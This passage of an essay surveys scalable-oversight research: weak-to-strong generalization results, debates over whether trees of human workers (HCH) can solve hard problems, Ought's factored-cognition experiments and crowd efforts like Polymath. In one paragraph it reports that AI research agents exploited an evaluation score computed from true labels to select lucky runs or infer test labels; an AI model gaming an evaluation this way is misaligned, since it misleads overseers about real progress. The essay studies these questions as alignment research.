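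$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

PGR stands for "performance gap recovered". If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is $12/20 = 0.6$.

On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap in some teacher-student pairs of similar size, but almost none with the smallest teachers. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

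A student that matched its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero, so these students succeeded by copying imperfectly. They had already learned a great deal in pretraining, and the task was apparently easier for them to learn than a small model's particular mistakes. Larger students repeated their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. With more training, the students started to copy the mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

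The weak labels therefore mostly bring out abilities that the student already has. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may be easier in their experiments than with superhuman models, because the pretraining text came from people who could already do these tasks well. A student that beats a small model hasn't necessarily beaten the people it learned from.

Burns and colleagues improved the results by also training the student to keep its own confident predictions when they disagreed with the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In chess, results improved with a chain of models, each labelling data for a somewhat larger one.

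EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the basic experiment with open models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters to teach one with 8 billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, but the researchers found only weak evidence that training for confidence helped. They also had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain, as we might expect, since relabeling adds no new information.

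Theoretical work suggests several reasons why imperfect copying helps. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found that students are more likely to outperform their teacher if they learn something close to the average prediction of many versions of the teacher, because averaging removes some of the errors of any one version. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found that with plenty of data a student can correct wrong labels early in training but then get worse if training continues.

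A stronger model may also learn more from how training changed a weak model than from copying the weak model itself. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small model with reinforcement learning and recorded which choices became more or less likely. They then used those changes to guide a stronger model during its own attempts. Copying the small model was not enough, because its answers also reflected the limitations of its size.

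The largest recent gains came from AI agents that searched for better training methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two people spent seven days tuning existing methods for judging chat answers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was within the noise.

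The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR computed from the correct labels. Some used these scores to pick lucky training runs or to work out the labels of individual test questions. Even the honest methods benefited, because the agents could check them against correct answers when choosing between them. People supervising a model that knew more than they did would have no correct labels from which to compute that score.

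## Is there anything a large enough tree of people could not work out?

Nora's tree can advise a school on heating, but people want advanced AI for much harder work, such as designing drugs or finding new mathematics. One simple argument is that a large enough tree can do anything a computer can, because a computer consists of simple parts that follow rules, and people can follow rules too. One worker could follow the instruction "if you are in state 3 and see a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 7", then pass the result to the next worker. With enough workers, the tree could run any program that fits in its messages, even an AI program far more capable than Nora.

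This doesn't help much, because the point of using copies of Nora was to keep her judgement, and a worker who writes a 0 and moves left can't tell whether the program is designing a vaccine or a weapon. Yudkowsky compares such a tree to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where someone who speaks no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The answers may be excellent, but the person inside doesn't understand them and so can't use them to order the food they like. Safety researchers sometimes call workers in this position "human transistors". To pass on Nora's judgement, the workers have to understand what they are doing well enough to notice when something is wrong.

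### What the complexity proofs assume

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger worked out which problems a tree could solve in theory. Hubinger's proofs assume that each worker can solve any problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. A perfect imitator of one such worker can solve those problems and no others.

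A tree can do more. It can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the question's length, however long it runs. One example is working out who wins from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size. The workers can run such a program if its memory always fits in one message. The top worker writes down the program's starting state and sends it on. Each worker who receives a state carries out one step and sends the new state to another worker. When the program finishes, the last worker reports the result and everyone above passes it back up.

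Hubinger soon improved the result in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. A worker asks about a single moment, such as which symbol the program was reading at step 1,000, instead of sending the whole memory. Whoever gets that question asks what the program was doing at step 999 and works out the answer from the replies. Even a program that runs for $2^{100}$ steps needs step numbers of only 31 digits, so the tree can solve every problem in EXP, where the number of steps may grow exponentially with the length of the question. With pointers, messages no longer limit the memory, and the tree can solve any problem that some program is guaranteed to answer correctly eventually.

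These results apply only to the ideal tree, and its workers must already know which program to run. A commenter on Hubinger's first proof pointed out that real people don't fit the mathematical description either, since nobody can multiply a trillion numbers together even though that problem is in P. Another commenter argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, no real model could match the ideal tree, so arguments that the ideal tree is safe wouldn't apply to anything we could build. The reply was that models always fall short of the ideal, but it's still useful to know what the ideal would do.

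A more basic problem is that the workers in every one of these proofs simulate a machine, so their judgement plays no part. Hubinger describes the proofs as something like analogies, and would instruct real workers not to run arbitrary programs. Hubinger expects that a tree of workers under careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than to be unsafe. But the proofs no longer show what such a tree can do.

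The proofs also don't cover mistakes that all workers share, like Nora's belief about heat pumps in cold weather. Shared mistakes are still an open problem in related work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a human judge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate and asks whether some form of the method could prevent questions that exploit such errors.

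### Flashes of insight

Hubinger's more practical condition is that people can always break a task they can't do into easier ones. This may not hold if the task needs a flash of insight.

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* takes its example from the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for such flashes. Someone once gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to $n$, where $n$ is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house $x$ add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. This works out to

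$$x^2 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

A tree could solve the puzzle by giving each possible value of $n$ to a different worker. One worker would report that a street of 288 houses works, with $x = 204$. Ramanujan instead gave a continued fraction (a fraction with another fraction in its denominator, and so on) that solves the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that as soon as he heard the problem, it was obvious that the answer was a continued fraction.

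Mathematicians have since confirmed nearly all of Ramanujan's results by ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so a tree of people could presumably check the continued fraction. It is much less clear whether any of them would think to try one.

Christiano argues that a tree can replace insight with a huge search, as long as it can judge the ideas reliably without being fooled. A commenter objected that brute force would be hopelessly slow. Christiano replied that the full tree never has to run, because the distilled model replaces nearly all of it. That seems right, but it moves the difficulty to training, where the model has to learn to give directly what the search would have found. For a problem like Ramanujan's, this may be no easier than learning to have the insight.

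### Knowing whatever a program knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposes a standard for deciding whether a tree is capable enough. For any computer program, a tree with slightly more computing power should be at least as well informed as the program. Christiano calls a system that meets this standard universal. The standard matters for safety because people want to use trees to supervise other AI systems. If one of those systems knew something the tree couldn't find out, it might be able to trick the tree.

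Suppose a program gives a new drug an 80% chance of working, and the tree gives it 30%. If the tree is better informed in Christiano's sense, someone who hears both numbers should believe the 30%, because the tree has already taken account of whatever the program knows. More formally, write $\mathbb{E}_A$ for the tree's expectations, $\mathbb{E}_C$ for the program's and $\mathbb{E}$ for those of a person judging between them. The tree dominates the program if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitable fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

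$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_A, \mathbb{E}_C)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_A[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_A, \mathbb{E}_C)\big]$$

So whatever the person learns about the two sets of beliefs, they still go by the tree's estimate. Whether a tree is universal depends on who is judging. A tree made of copies of Alice can't be universal from Paul's point of view if Paul knows things that Alice doesn't.

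The standard is demanding because a program can work well without anyone knowing why. Suppose a program tries millions of simple rules until it finds some that predict past poker games. Its record is a good reason to trust it, so the tree can't ignore it. If one rule is that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he is lying, the tree can read the rule, check it against the same games and start using it. The tree has a harder task if the program simulates every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are sitting. The simulation implies a great deal about what Alice will do next, but the tree first has to work out which atoms are Alice. Christiano suggests that the tree could try many ways of connecting atoms to people and keep those that explain other known facts.

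A program that proved theorems the way Ramanujan did might be even harder to understand. A commenter on the Ramanujan essay argued that the tree might have to invent a new theory of reasoning to understand such a program, and that the computation this takes could grow much faster than the computation needed to run the program. A tree with only slightly more computing power than the program would then not have enough. The tree could instead reject any program it can't understand within some fixed multiple of the program's running time. This would be safer, but the tree might reject the most capable programs.

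Christiano doesn't claim that HCH meets the standard. Workers who could receive any message would probably behave badly in response to some of them, so Christiano would restrict the messages they can receive. He also expects practical versions to need further mechanisms.

### A new field in 15-minute shifts

The hardest cases for both Hubinger's condition and universality are tasks that take people years of immersion. In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano imagines workers who have one day each, have never encountered calculus, and have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Perhaps nobody could learn the theory in a day. If so, the understanding would have to be spread over many people, who would still need to write correct sentences about it. Christiano writes, "This sounds like a hard problem." In *Understanding Iterated Distillation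 and Amplification*, William Saunders (the William_S of the earlier discussion) considers a smaller version, asking whether people with 15 minutes each can solve a problem from a mathematics textbook if none of them understands the material.

At 250 words a minute, a worker can read 3,750 words in 15 minutes if they do nothing else. Eighty workers would be needed to read a 300,000-word textbook once, and each would know only their own few pages. One person could read the whole book twice in a 40-hour week at that speed, although mathematics usually takes much longer to read.

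Commenters on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a 2018 essay by Yudkowsky, argued about where the limit lies. Christiano asked one sceptic whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, would really fail to match one scientist with a year. The sceptic thought they would probably succeed, since each might need only a day or two to catch up on earlier work, but said that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not replace even one scientist with a week, unless they became human transistors. The sceptic guessed that the minimum time each person needs is between 30 minutes and a week. Another commenter was more pessimistic about creative science, where catching up might take the whole week.

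Hubinger's condition is hard to apply here because whether a question is easy depends on what the worker already knows. A physicist can tell in seconds whether a term in an equation is small enough to ignore near the Earth. For someone who has never seen the equation, that question is no easier than the original. Breaking up the work helps much less if every piece requires the same years of study.

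Universality allows for some of this. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts that a tree will lose some of its workers' abilities. Someone who speaks French can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, and if no worker sees the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. The tree may end up looking words up in a dictionary like a beginner. Christiano can accept this if the tree can relearn French from whatever material it has. He leaves open whether workers who can only respond to, say, the billion most common messages could still build up any understanding at all from data. If they could, a giant table of their answers, used often enough, could produce arbitrarily sophisticated thinking. The textbook example is a good reason to doubt that they could.

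### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky's essay has a similar example, in which each worker is clever but starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can get as far as algebra by evening. He asks how such workers could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. He chose this method because no simple everyday metaphor would let someone use it without understanding calculus. He saw no way for the workers to invent it except by running an AI program they don't understand.

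Christiano later answered that people can distribute any work they can write down formally. To differentiate $x^2 \sin x$, one worker can recall the product rule while two others differentiate $x^2$ and $\sin x$, and none of them needs to picture a slope. In this view, intuition is mainly a faster way to reach conclusions that formal work would also reach, and a tree has plenty of time. This is plausible when the method already exists, but inventing a method also requires someone to see which calculations are worth doing, so the insight problem remains. Christiano also acknowledged a safety problem, since workers who only manipulate formulas may not notice that a theory is doing something harmful as well as making predictions. The hope is that any harmful scheme would require its own reasoning, which other workers could break down and inspect.

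They also disagreed about whether a tree of good workers would itself be good. Yudkowsky argued that if no worker has an overall view, the workers' good intentions needn't affect what the tree does. Christiano agreed that good workers aren't enough, but said that a system goes wrong only because something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing. His plan is to start with weak agents that don't optimize for the wrong thing, combine them in ways that don't introduce such optimization, and repeat.

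Yudkowsky argued that a loop with no outside measure of success can only bring out ability that is already there. Christiano conceded that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected even people with very little time to eventually reach good enough answers. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90, given a day each, would ever invent the wheel.

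Yudkowsky thought that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the usual dangers of reinforcement learning, but that nobody could build one safely. It is harder to play Go exactly like a particular master than to beat that master, so an AI that could copy people perfectly would already be superintelligent. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't realistic. Even if a tree of people could work out everything we need, the safety of Christiano's plan would also depend on the amplified system inspecting the weaker model and on separate methods for preventing that model's worst behaviour. Christiano called both hard problems.

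### Would copies of one person work better than a company?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that we already know how badly people divide up thinking, because companies try it every day. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". Most people in real bureaucracies want to help, yet the organisations are often incompetent because good coordination is scarce, and so are people who can connect different specialists' work.

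One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who asks a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. A commenter with experience of engineering teams added that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they explain things to each other constantly. Sometimes the best fix for a problem in the laser is to change the software, and only someone who understands both will see that. The commenter was sure that replacing the ten with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

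Others replied that companies achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth agreed that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show. But a company usually has employees who each do a large part of the thinking, which nobody in a tree can do. A tree can also fail because a single important subproblem can't be divided.

Wei Dai was also sceptical of HCH but thought this argument proved too much. Economists' explanations of why companies exist, and why they waste so much, depend on people having different interests. An employee may hide mistakes to get a promotion, or exaggerate what a project needs. If everyone had the same goals, most of these costs would disappear from the economists' models. Copies of one person have nearly the same goals, and a theoretical tree also has unlimited free labour, so it is unclear why these two advantages wouldn't be enough.

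Wentworth answered that assigning credit is hard even among people who agree. To improve, a group has to find out which contributions helped and which did harm, and goodwill doesn't provide that information. Suppose the school follows Nora's advice, keeps burning gas and later discovers that the heat pump would have been cheaper. All twelve people in the tree wanted to help, and none of them made an obvious error. Tracing the problem to a few words missing from the question about electricity would take real work, and far more in a tree of 111,111 people.

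Another participant in the discussion described a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but spent hours every week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. They saved most of that time by having each person estimate the risk of their activities and pay the house based on that estimate. The payments helped because they showed people how much risk their choices imposed on the others, not because anyone had been cheating. Wei Dai didn't dispute this, but pointed out that a tree with unlimited free labour can do a lot of detailed work.

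Wentworth's best evidence came from startups of about 20 people, who mostly shared a goal but still had many coordination problems, so selfishness probably doesn't explain all of them. But even those people were not copies of one another, and they had no chance to perfect their way of working together. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, argued that this last difference is important because every worker in the tree is the same model. Developers only have to train it once in an elaborate way of cooperating, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if so much depends on it, researchers should be testing it on people.

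### Messages that spread because they persuade

Wentworth also described how a tree of honest people could go wrong. A worker far down the tree ignores the question and instead argues persuasively for something they say the person at the top urgently needs to know. The next person is convinced and passes it on. Each person can pass on only some of what they receive, so the messages that reach the top are the ones people most want to repeat, whether or not they are true.

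A larger tree makes this problem worse. In the tree of 111,111 people, 100,000 are on the bottom level. If each of them has a one-in-100,000 chance of writing something false that everybody finds irresistible, about 63% of questions to the tree will produce at least one such message. Honest workers can also add to the problem unintentionally, because leaving out the evidence against an answer makes it more convincing and so more likely to travel upwards.

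Christiano considers this a serious concern and has warned that ideas spreading through the group could come to act like agents with their own goals. One proposed defence is to break every question into pieces too simple to carry a misleading argument. Christiano would feel fairly safe if each worker could only receive messages from a set about as varied as $10^8$ random questions, and quite unsafe at $10^{30}$. A team could search for harmful messages in advance, and Christiano estimates that ten people could write about two million test questions a year.

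However, restricting messages to tiny, simple questions means that workers understand less of the task. It isn't clear how they could then do complicated work except by mechanically following simple rules, like transistors in a computer. Hubinger doubts that a tree with such narrow messages could do very much. Longer messages bring back the risk of manipulation, and no one has shown that any length is both safe and useful.

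Regular contact with the real world might help, because a persuasive claim can still fail a test. John Wentworth was much more optimistic about trees whose workers could run experiments. He also thought that a small team of copies of himself would do better than one, but he suspected that most people would say the same of themselves and be wrong.

### What could an experiment settle?

Christiano wanted to use experiments to settle the dispute about dividing hard problems. In the 2018 discussion, Christiano thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting like transistors in a computer. Christiano hoped to see good demonstrations of this within a year or two. When someone asked about them two years later, Christiano said that they had probably not appeared and that progress on easier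 questions had been much slower than hoped.

Experiments with people can show how much worse a group does as its shifts get shorter, for instance from a week to a day to 15 minutes. They can also test part of the disagreement between Wentworth and Wei Dai. If researchers pay a group only for its joint result and the members still can't work out where they went wrong, selfishness isn't the main problem. To study how arguments spread, researchers could plant a persuasive false message and see whether it reaches the top of the tree more often than a dull true one.

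Universality is much harder to test, because it is a claim about every possible program. Experiments with small groups also can't show what an enormous tree would do. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of about $2^{100}$ people, and Shah expects such a tree to have strategies that no human organisation could use. Shah would therefore not give up on amplification if a few dozen people failed to solve a hard textbook exercise. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that people could defend almost any idea by saying it might start to work at a size nobody can test.

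## What happened when people with minutes each tried to solve hard problems together?

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran experiments with volunteers on what it called factored cognition, which means solving a hard thinking task through small, self-contained subtasks whose workers don't see the whole. Ought (2018) announced two prototypes, including Mosaic, which became a web app where people answer questions by asking one another subquestions. In the first experiments, volunteers had between 90 seconds and ten minutes per turn, less than the 15 minutes that Nora's helpers get.

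### A relay of programmers

The first large test began as a game that Buck Shlegeris suggested. Each player works on a hard programming problem for ten minutes, then passes everything to a player who is new to the problem. Shlegeris thought turns of ten seconds would be hopeless and turns of two weeks much easier, and he wanted to know how the slowdown depended on the length of a turn.

Ben Goldhaber ran the game for Ought from September to November 2018, with puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually need a short program to solve. One asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the problem. Each later player could read and add to a shared document and edit the code, until someone got the answer the website accepts.

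In the relay, 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four of them in 48 hours of work. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

At 20 to 90 minutes per problem, one person would need 13 to 60 hours for all 40, so a good programmer might have solved most of them in the time the relay took to solve four. This comparison is unfair to the relay because many chains stopped before a solo player would have finished. The average problem got only about 70 minutes of work, and Ought reports that 15 of the 40 got fewer than five turns. Some volunteers couldn't have solved the problems alone either, and the experiment had no control group of people working alone. Goldhaber's team therefore concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at problems like these.

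The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program treated a number's first digit as missing, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. The website could reject a wrong answer, but it couldn't point to the faulty line. To find it, a player had ten minutes to understand the problem and a good deal of code, which was hardly enough time to read them.

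One participant remembered making the most progress when earlier players had left a clear next step. On a problem about primes, that step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone can do in about ten minutes without knowing what the test is for. At other times, the participant opened a ten-page document with no obvious next step and spent the whole turn reading it.

Players gradually learned to label their notes and cross out dead ends so that the next person knew what to skip. Ought also found it helpful when players used part of their turn to prepare the next turn, kept a list of tasks that were ready to start, and wrote tests for finished pieces. A test might have kept the chain of 41 from failing, because only one ten-digit number, 9876543210, meets that problem's conditions, and a program that overlooks the first digit would fail to count it.

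More explanation doesn't always help, though. In a controlled experiment, people took turns trying to improve how they used a tool, and each could pass only limited information to the next. Passing on a theory of why something worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too early.

Wentworth's 2022 essay on HCH concludes that people in the relay "utterly failed" to divide the problems, a much stronger claim than any Goldhaber's team made. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched the published results, but the accounts differ. He remembered the turns as five minutes long, though he wasn't sure. Goldhaber's team mentions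 no lone solver, and describes one problem that players solved in three turns by building on each other's work and another on which seven people made good progress without finishing.

The participant's story may still be true of some problems. Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah predicted that the fifth player might ignore the earlier notes, work out the answer and leave others to write the code. Shah also expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long as one person on a problem that one person can solve in about five hours.

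### Ninety seconds per question

Relay players could organise the work however they liked, but Mosaic participants had to organise it as a tree of questions. Each person saw one question at a time, without the rest of the tree, and could answer it or ask subquestions. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations. They mostly answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

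According to Ought, questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, about 12 times as long. The participants finished only a few of the questions they tried, though Ought thought they could have finished many or all of them with more time.

Coordinating the work was part of the difficulty. Ought first planned to have a person assign questions to participants, but this was harder than expected, so Ought used a program instead. Participants also had no settled rule about whether to use up spare time or give it back to the rest of the tree.

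The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limits on how much they could read and write, such as 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", people who could see everything and had unlimited time. An oracle answered the subquestions that a group could obviously manage, so the other participants could work on the ones where this was unclear. This makes an experiment feasible, but it relies on Ought being right about which subquestions are easy.

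Ought thought that factored cognition was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part. That seems right, because a tree of people is supposed to solve problems that its members can't, and any of these participants could have answered an SAT question alone.

### From writing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought stopped splitting the work of writing an answer among several people and started splitting the work of judging answers other people had written. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that writing an answer to any interesting question this way took an extremely large tree of subtasks. Checking an answer is often easier than writing one, as with a finished Sudoku. And if an expert or a trained model can already give good answers, there is no need to produce them again with a tree.

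Another of Ought's reasons was that a model that can't copy a demonstration exactly will produce something slightly different, and the demonstration alone doesn't show whether the difference matters. But a judge can say which of two imperfect answers is better. Ought was in effect moving from imitative amplification towards amplification that trains a model on ratings.

The first judging experiments used album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. Two experts read a whole review and gave different answers to a question about it, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between the answers, and one of the experts was trying to trick the judge. The experts could lie about anything except quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge, who chose between the experts' answers to it in the same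 way.

Ought did not manage to show that people with minutes each can reliably solve hard problems together. One tree of 42 subquestions ran for over two months, with 195 pieces of work by 22 people, and never reached a decision. To get trees to finish, Ought had the two experts agree to explore a single branch and concede the rest to each other.

Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win. But many of the strategies players tried suited only album reviews or the rules of the game, so Ought's own staff took over designing them. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question, and a single mistake could let the dishonest expert win. To address this, Ought proposed giving each piece of work to several people and having them vote.

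### One step of an argument at a time

In January 2020, Ought published a simpler experiment that left out the questioning. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built an argument for it from smaller claims and supporting quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it.

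Each judge saw only one step, not the review or the whole argument, and estimated how likely the step's conclusion was given the evidence shown. At least four people judged each step, and the system accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

Ought analysed 2,722 judgements of 49 arguments, about half of them for false claims. Each argument came in three versions of increasing depth:

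| Depth | Evidence for the claim | Accuracy | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.55 | 8% | 100% |
| 1 | Quotations | 0.65 | 36% | 82% |
| 2 | Smaller claims, each with quotations | 0.69 | 42% | 91% |

These figures make the method look better than it was, because Ought chose two settings after seeing the data, picking the pair that worked best at each depth. One setting determined whose estimate counted for a step, such as the median judge's or the most doubtful judge's. The other determined how high that estimate had to be for the step to pass.

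The first row shows how much this can help. At depth 0, the judges had no evidence, and when they had to pick "true" or "false" they were right about only 20 of 51 claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The fitted settings reached 0.55 by rejecting all but two claims, which happened to be true.

At depth 2, accuracy was 0.67 when nearly the most doubtful judge decided each step and the pass mark was 29%. It fell to 0.55, no better than the result without evidence, when the median judge decided and the pass mark was 75%. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is about two arguments, and some of the depth-2 judges had more text to read. Ought's staff wrote the claims knowing what the experiment was for, and chose ones that suited a depth-2 argument.

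Evans (2020) announced these results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai commented that they did not seem very conclusive and asked whether more would follow.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim, simplified here, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. One supporting quotation described them as "rich kids angry at their parents", and another described a movie about "slumming brats". The whole review makes clear that the activists are in their twenties and that the reviewer was calling them immature. One of them, for example, has graduated from college. But anyone who saw only the quotations would probably accept the claim.

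The second expert knew this but could reply only with quotations totaling up to 200 characters. The evidence was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the expert couldn't find a short enough passage that made it clear.

The ban on explanations was part of the problem, and Ought suggested lifting it. An explanation such as "One of these kids has a degree" would easily have fitted. But the judge would then need a way to check that the expert was telling the truth, which would add a step and make the tree larger. Some reviews are even harder to divide. In one, a whole paragraph of description made a film sound good, although no single sentence did.

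Judges were also bad at noticing what was missing. At one setting, the system wrongly accepted nine arguments, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence. Similarly, in the question about the school's electricity, words were missing but no single step looked wrong.

By 2022, Ought had moved on to language models. Looking back, it said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing how to divide it. When an experiment failed, Ought found it hard to tell whether the task or the method was at fault, and the findings seemed "brittle".

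The change had started with small projects in 2019. One system used the language model GPT-2 to split a question into subquestions, then looked up the answers on Google and combined them. It answered about 30% of a standard set of questions correctly. Later posts by Ought concern forecasting and then Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. To find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, such a system might split the question into whether the patients knew who got which treatment and whether the researchers did. At the lowest level, a model only has to determine whether one paragraph mentions a placebo.

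### Groups that could see the whole problem

Large groups have sometimes done very well on hard problems, but they worked differently from a tree. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, widely considered the reigning world chess champion, played a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Three years earlier, another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an internet crowd.

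Kasparov's opponents were much better organised. Four young players recommended moves, and the voters could discuss them on a bulletin board. One of the four, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, kept a tree of possible continuations and updated it as people posted ideas and refutations. Stronger players began sending her their analysis. From the 10th move to the 50th, the crowd chose Krush's recommendation every time, even on the 18th, when the other three advisers all preferred a different move.

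Chess analysis is easy to divide because someone can check whether a reply refutes a move without following the rest of the discussion. But Krush knew the whole analysis tree, and the other players could consult it. Many of them also used chess programs, so people weren't doing all the work, and the crowd still lost to one man with a couple of advisers.

Mathematicians have had a clearer success. In January 2009, Timothy Gowers asked the readers of his blog to help find a new kind of proof of a theorem in combinatorics by posting partial ideas as they had them. Seven weeks later, he announced that they had probably found one. Over 40 people contributed in all. This began the Polymath projects.

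Later projects had mixed results. Polymath5 worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem for much of 2010 without solving it. Terence Tao, who had taken part, solved it in 2015, using some of the project's arguments together with recent advances by others. Polymath8 built on methods from Yitang Zhang and James Maynard to show that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are at most 246 apart. In both cases, much of the decisive insight came from outside the project. This fits the worry that trees are bad at insight, though two projects are too few to establish it.

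HCH would lack most of what these groups relied on. The groups' members could read the whole problem, stay with it for weeks and choose the parts they were good at. Krush and Gowers could follow the discussion from the beginning and help decide where it should go next.

A tree could replace some of this. Workers could store their answers where others could find them, much as Krush did, and a new worker could start from a summary. But in basic HCH nobody would think about the problem for more than 15 minutes, so workers would share Krush's sense of which moves deserved attention only as far as someone could write it down.

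None of these cases shows how much a group gains over one person with the same total number of hours. Kasparov's opponents surely spent far more time on the game than he did. The missing comparison matters less for HCH, where labour is supposed to be almost free, but it makes even the successes weak evidence that dividing up the thinking was efficient.

### Small trees and vast ones

The chain of 41 programmers thought for about seven hours in total, compared with 27,800 hours for the tree of 111,111 people, so its failure is weak evidence against a tree that large. The volunteers also had little practice. Ought noticed that relay players usually needed several turns to learn to make a small contribution and help the next person, instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves. Developers would have to teach an amplified model this only once.

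But a larger tree helps only with some kinds of difficulty. If dividing a question always made it take 12 times as long, a larger tree could easily make up for the slowdown, provided labour was almost free. If the slowdown is 12-fold for a ten-minute question, 1,000-fold for a week's work and without limit for a year's work, no tree would be large enough to do the year's work. Ought has a rough figure only for short reading questions. To find out how the slowdown grows, researchers would need to give trained teams problems of increasing length and compare them with people working alone.

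The bug in the long relay raises the same question, because one failed chain can't show whether more players would have found it. Suppose 30 players worked on the code after the mistake appeared. If each had a 5% chance of finding it, all 30 would miss it about a fifth of the time, and another hundred players would almost certainly find it. But if finding it takes 20 minutes of uninterrupted reading, and players can't leave notes that save the next person any of that time, no number of players with ten minutes each will find it.

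Small groups might also do better if software reused their earlier work. Ought tried this on purely mechanical tasks in a prototype called Affable. After a programmer answered the subquestions needed to evaluate two short expressions in a very simple programming language, the software could evaluate all other expressions by itself. Mosaic had no such feature, and film reviews are much less repetitive than computer code, so it is unclear how much labour this would save on questions that need judgement.

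Longer turns are another option. Shah would have been considerably more optimistic about the relay if each player had had 30 minutes, even on somewhat harder problems. But longer turns make training harder, because the model needs many examples of a person's complete turn. People can supply thousands of ten-minute examples fairly easily, but very few that last a year. If difficult research requires turns of several weeks, a developer could still build a tree of imitators, but would first have to train a model to imitate several weeks of a person's work.

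## Do trees of language models solve what one model cannot?

A tree of language models can be much larger than Ought's trees of volunteers, because a model can answer a small question in seconds for a fraction of a cent. Some of these trees have completed tasks that a single call to the same model can't. How much these results support amplification depends on who worked out how to divide the task, and on how well one model would have done with the same amount of computing.

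### Arithmetic and novels

EleutherAI ran an early test with GPT-3, which was a pure imitator because it had learned only to predict text. GPT-3 had to evaluate nested expressions such as $(9 + (1 - 3) \times 7) \times 6$, where greater depth means a longer chain of operations. Before each question it saw ten solved examples, which showed every intermediate step in one version of the test and only the answer in the other.

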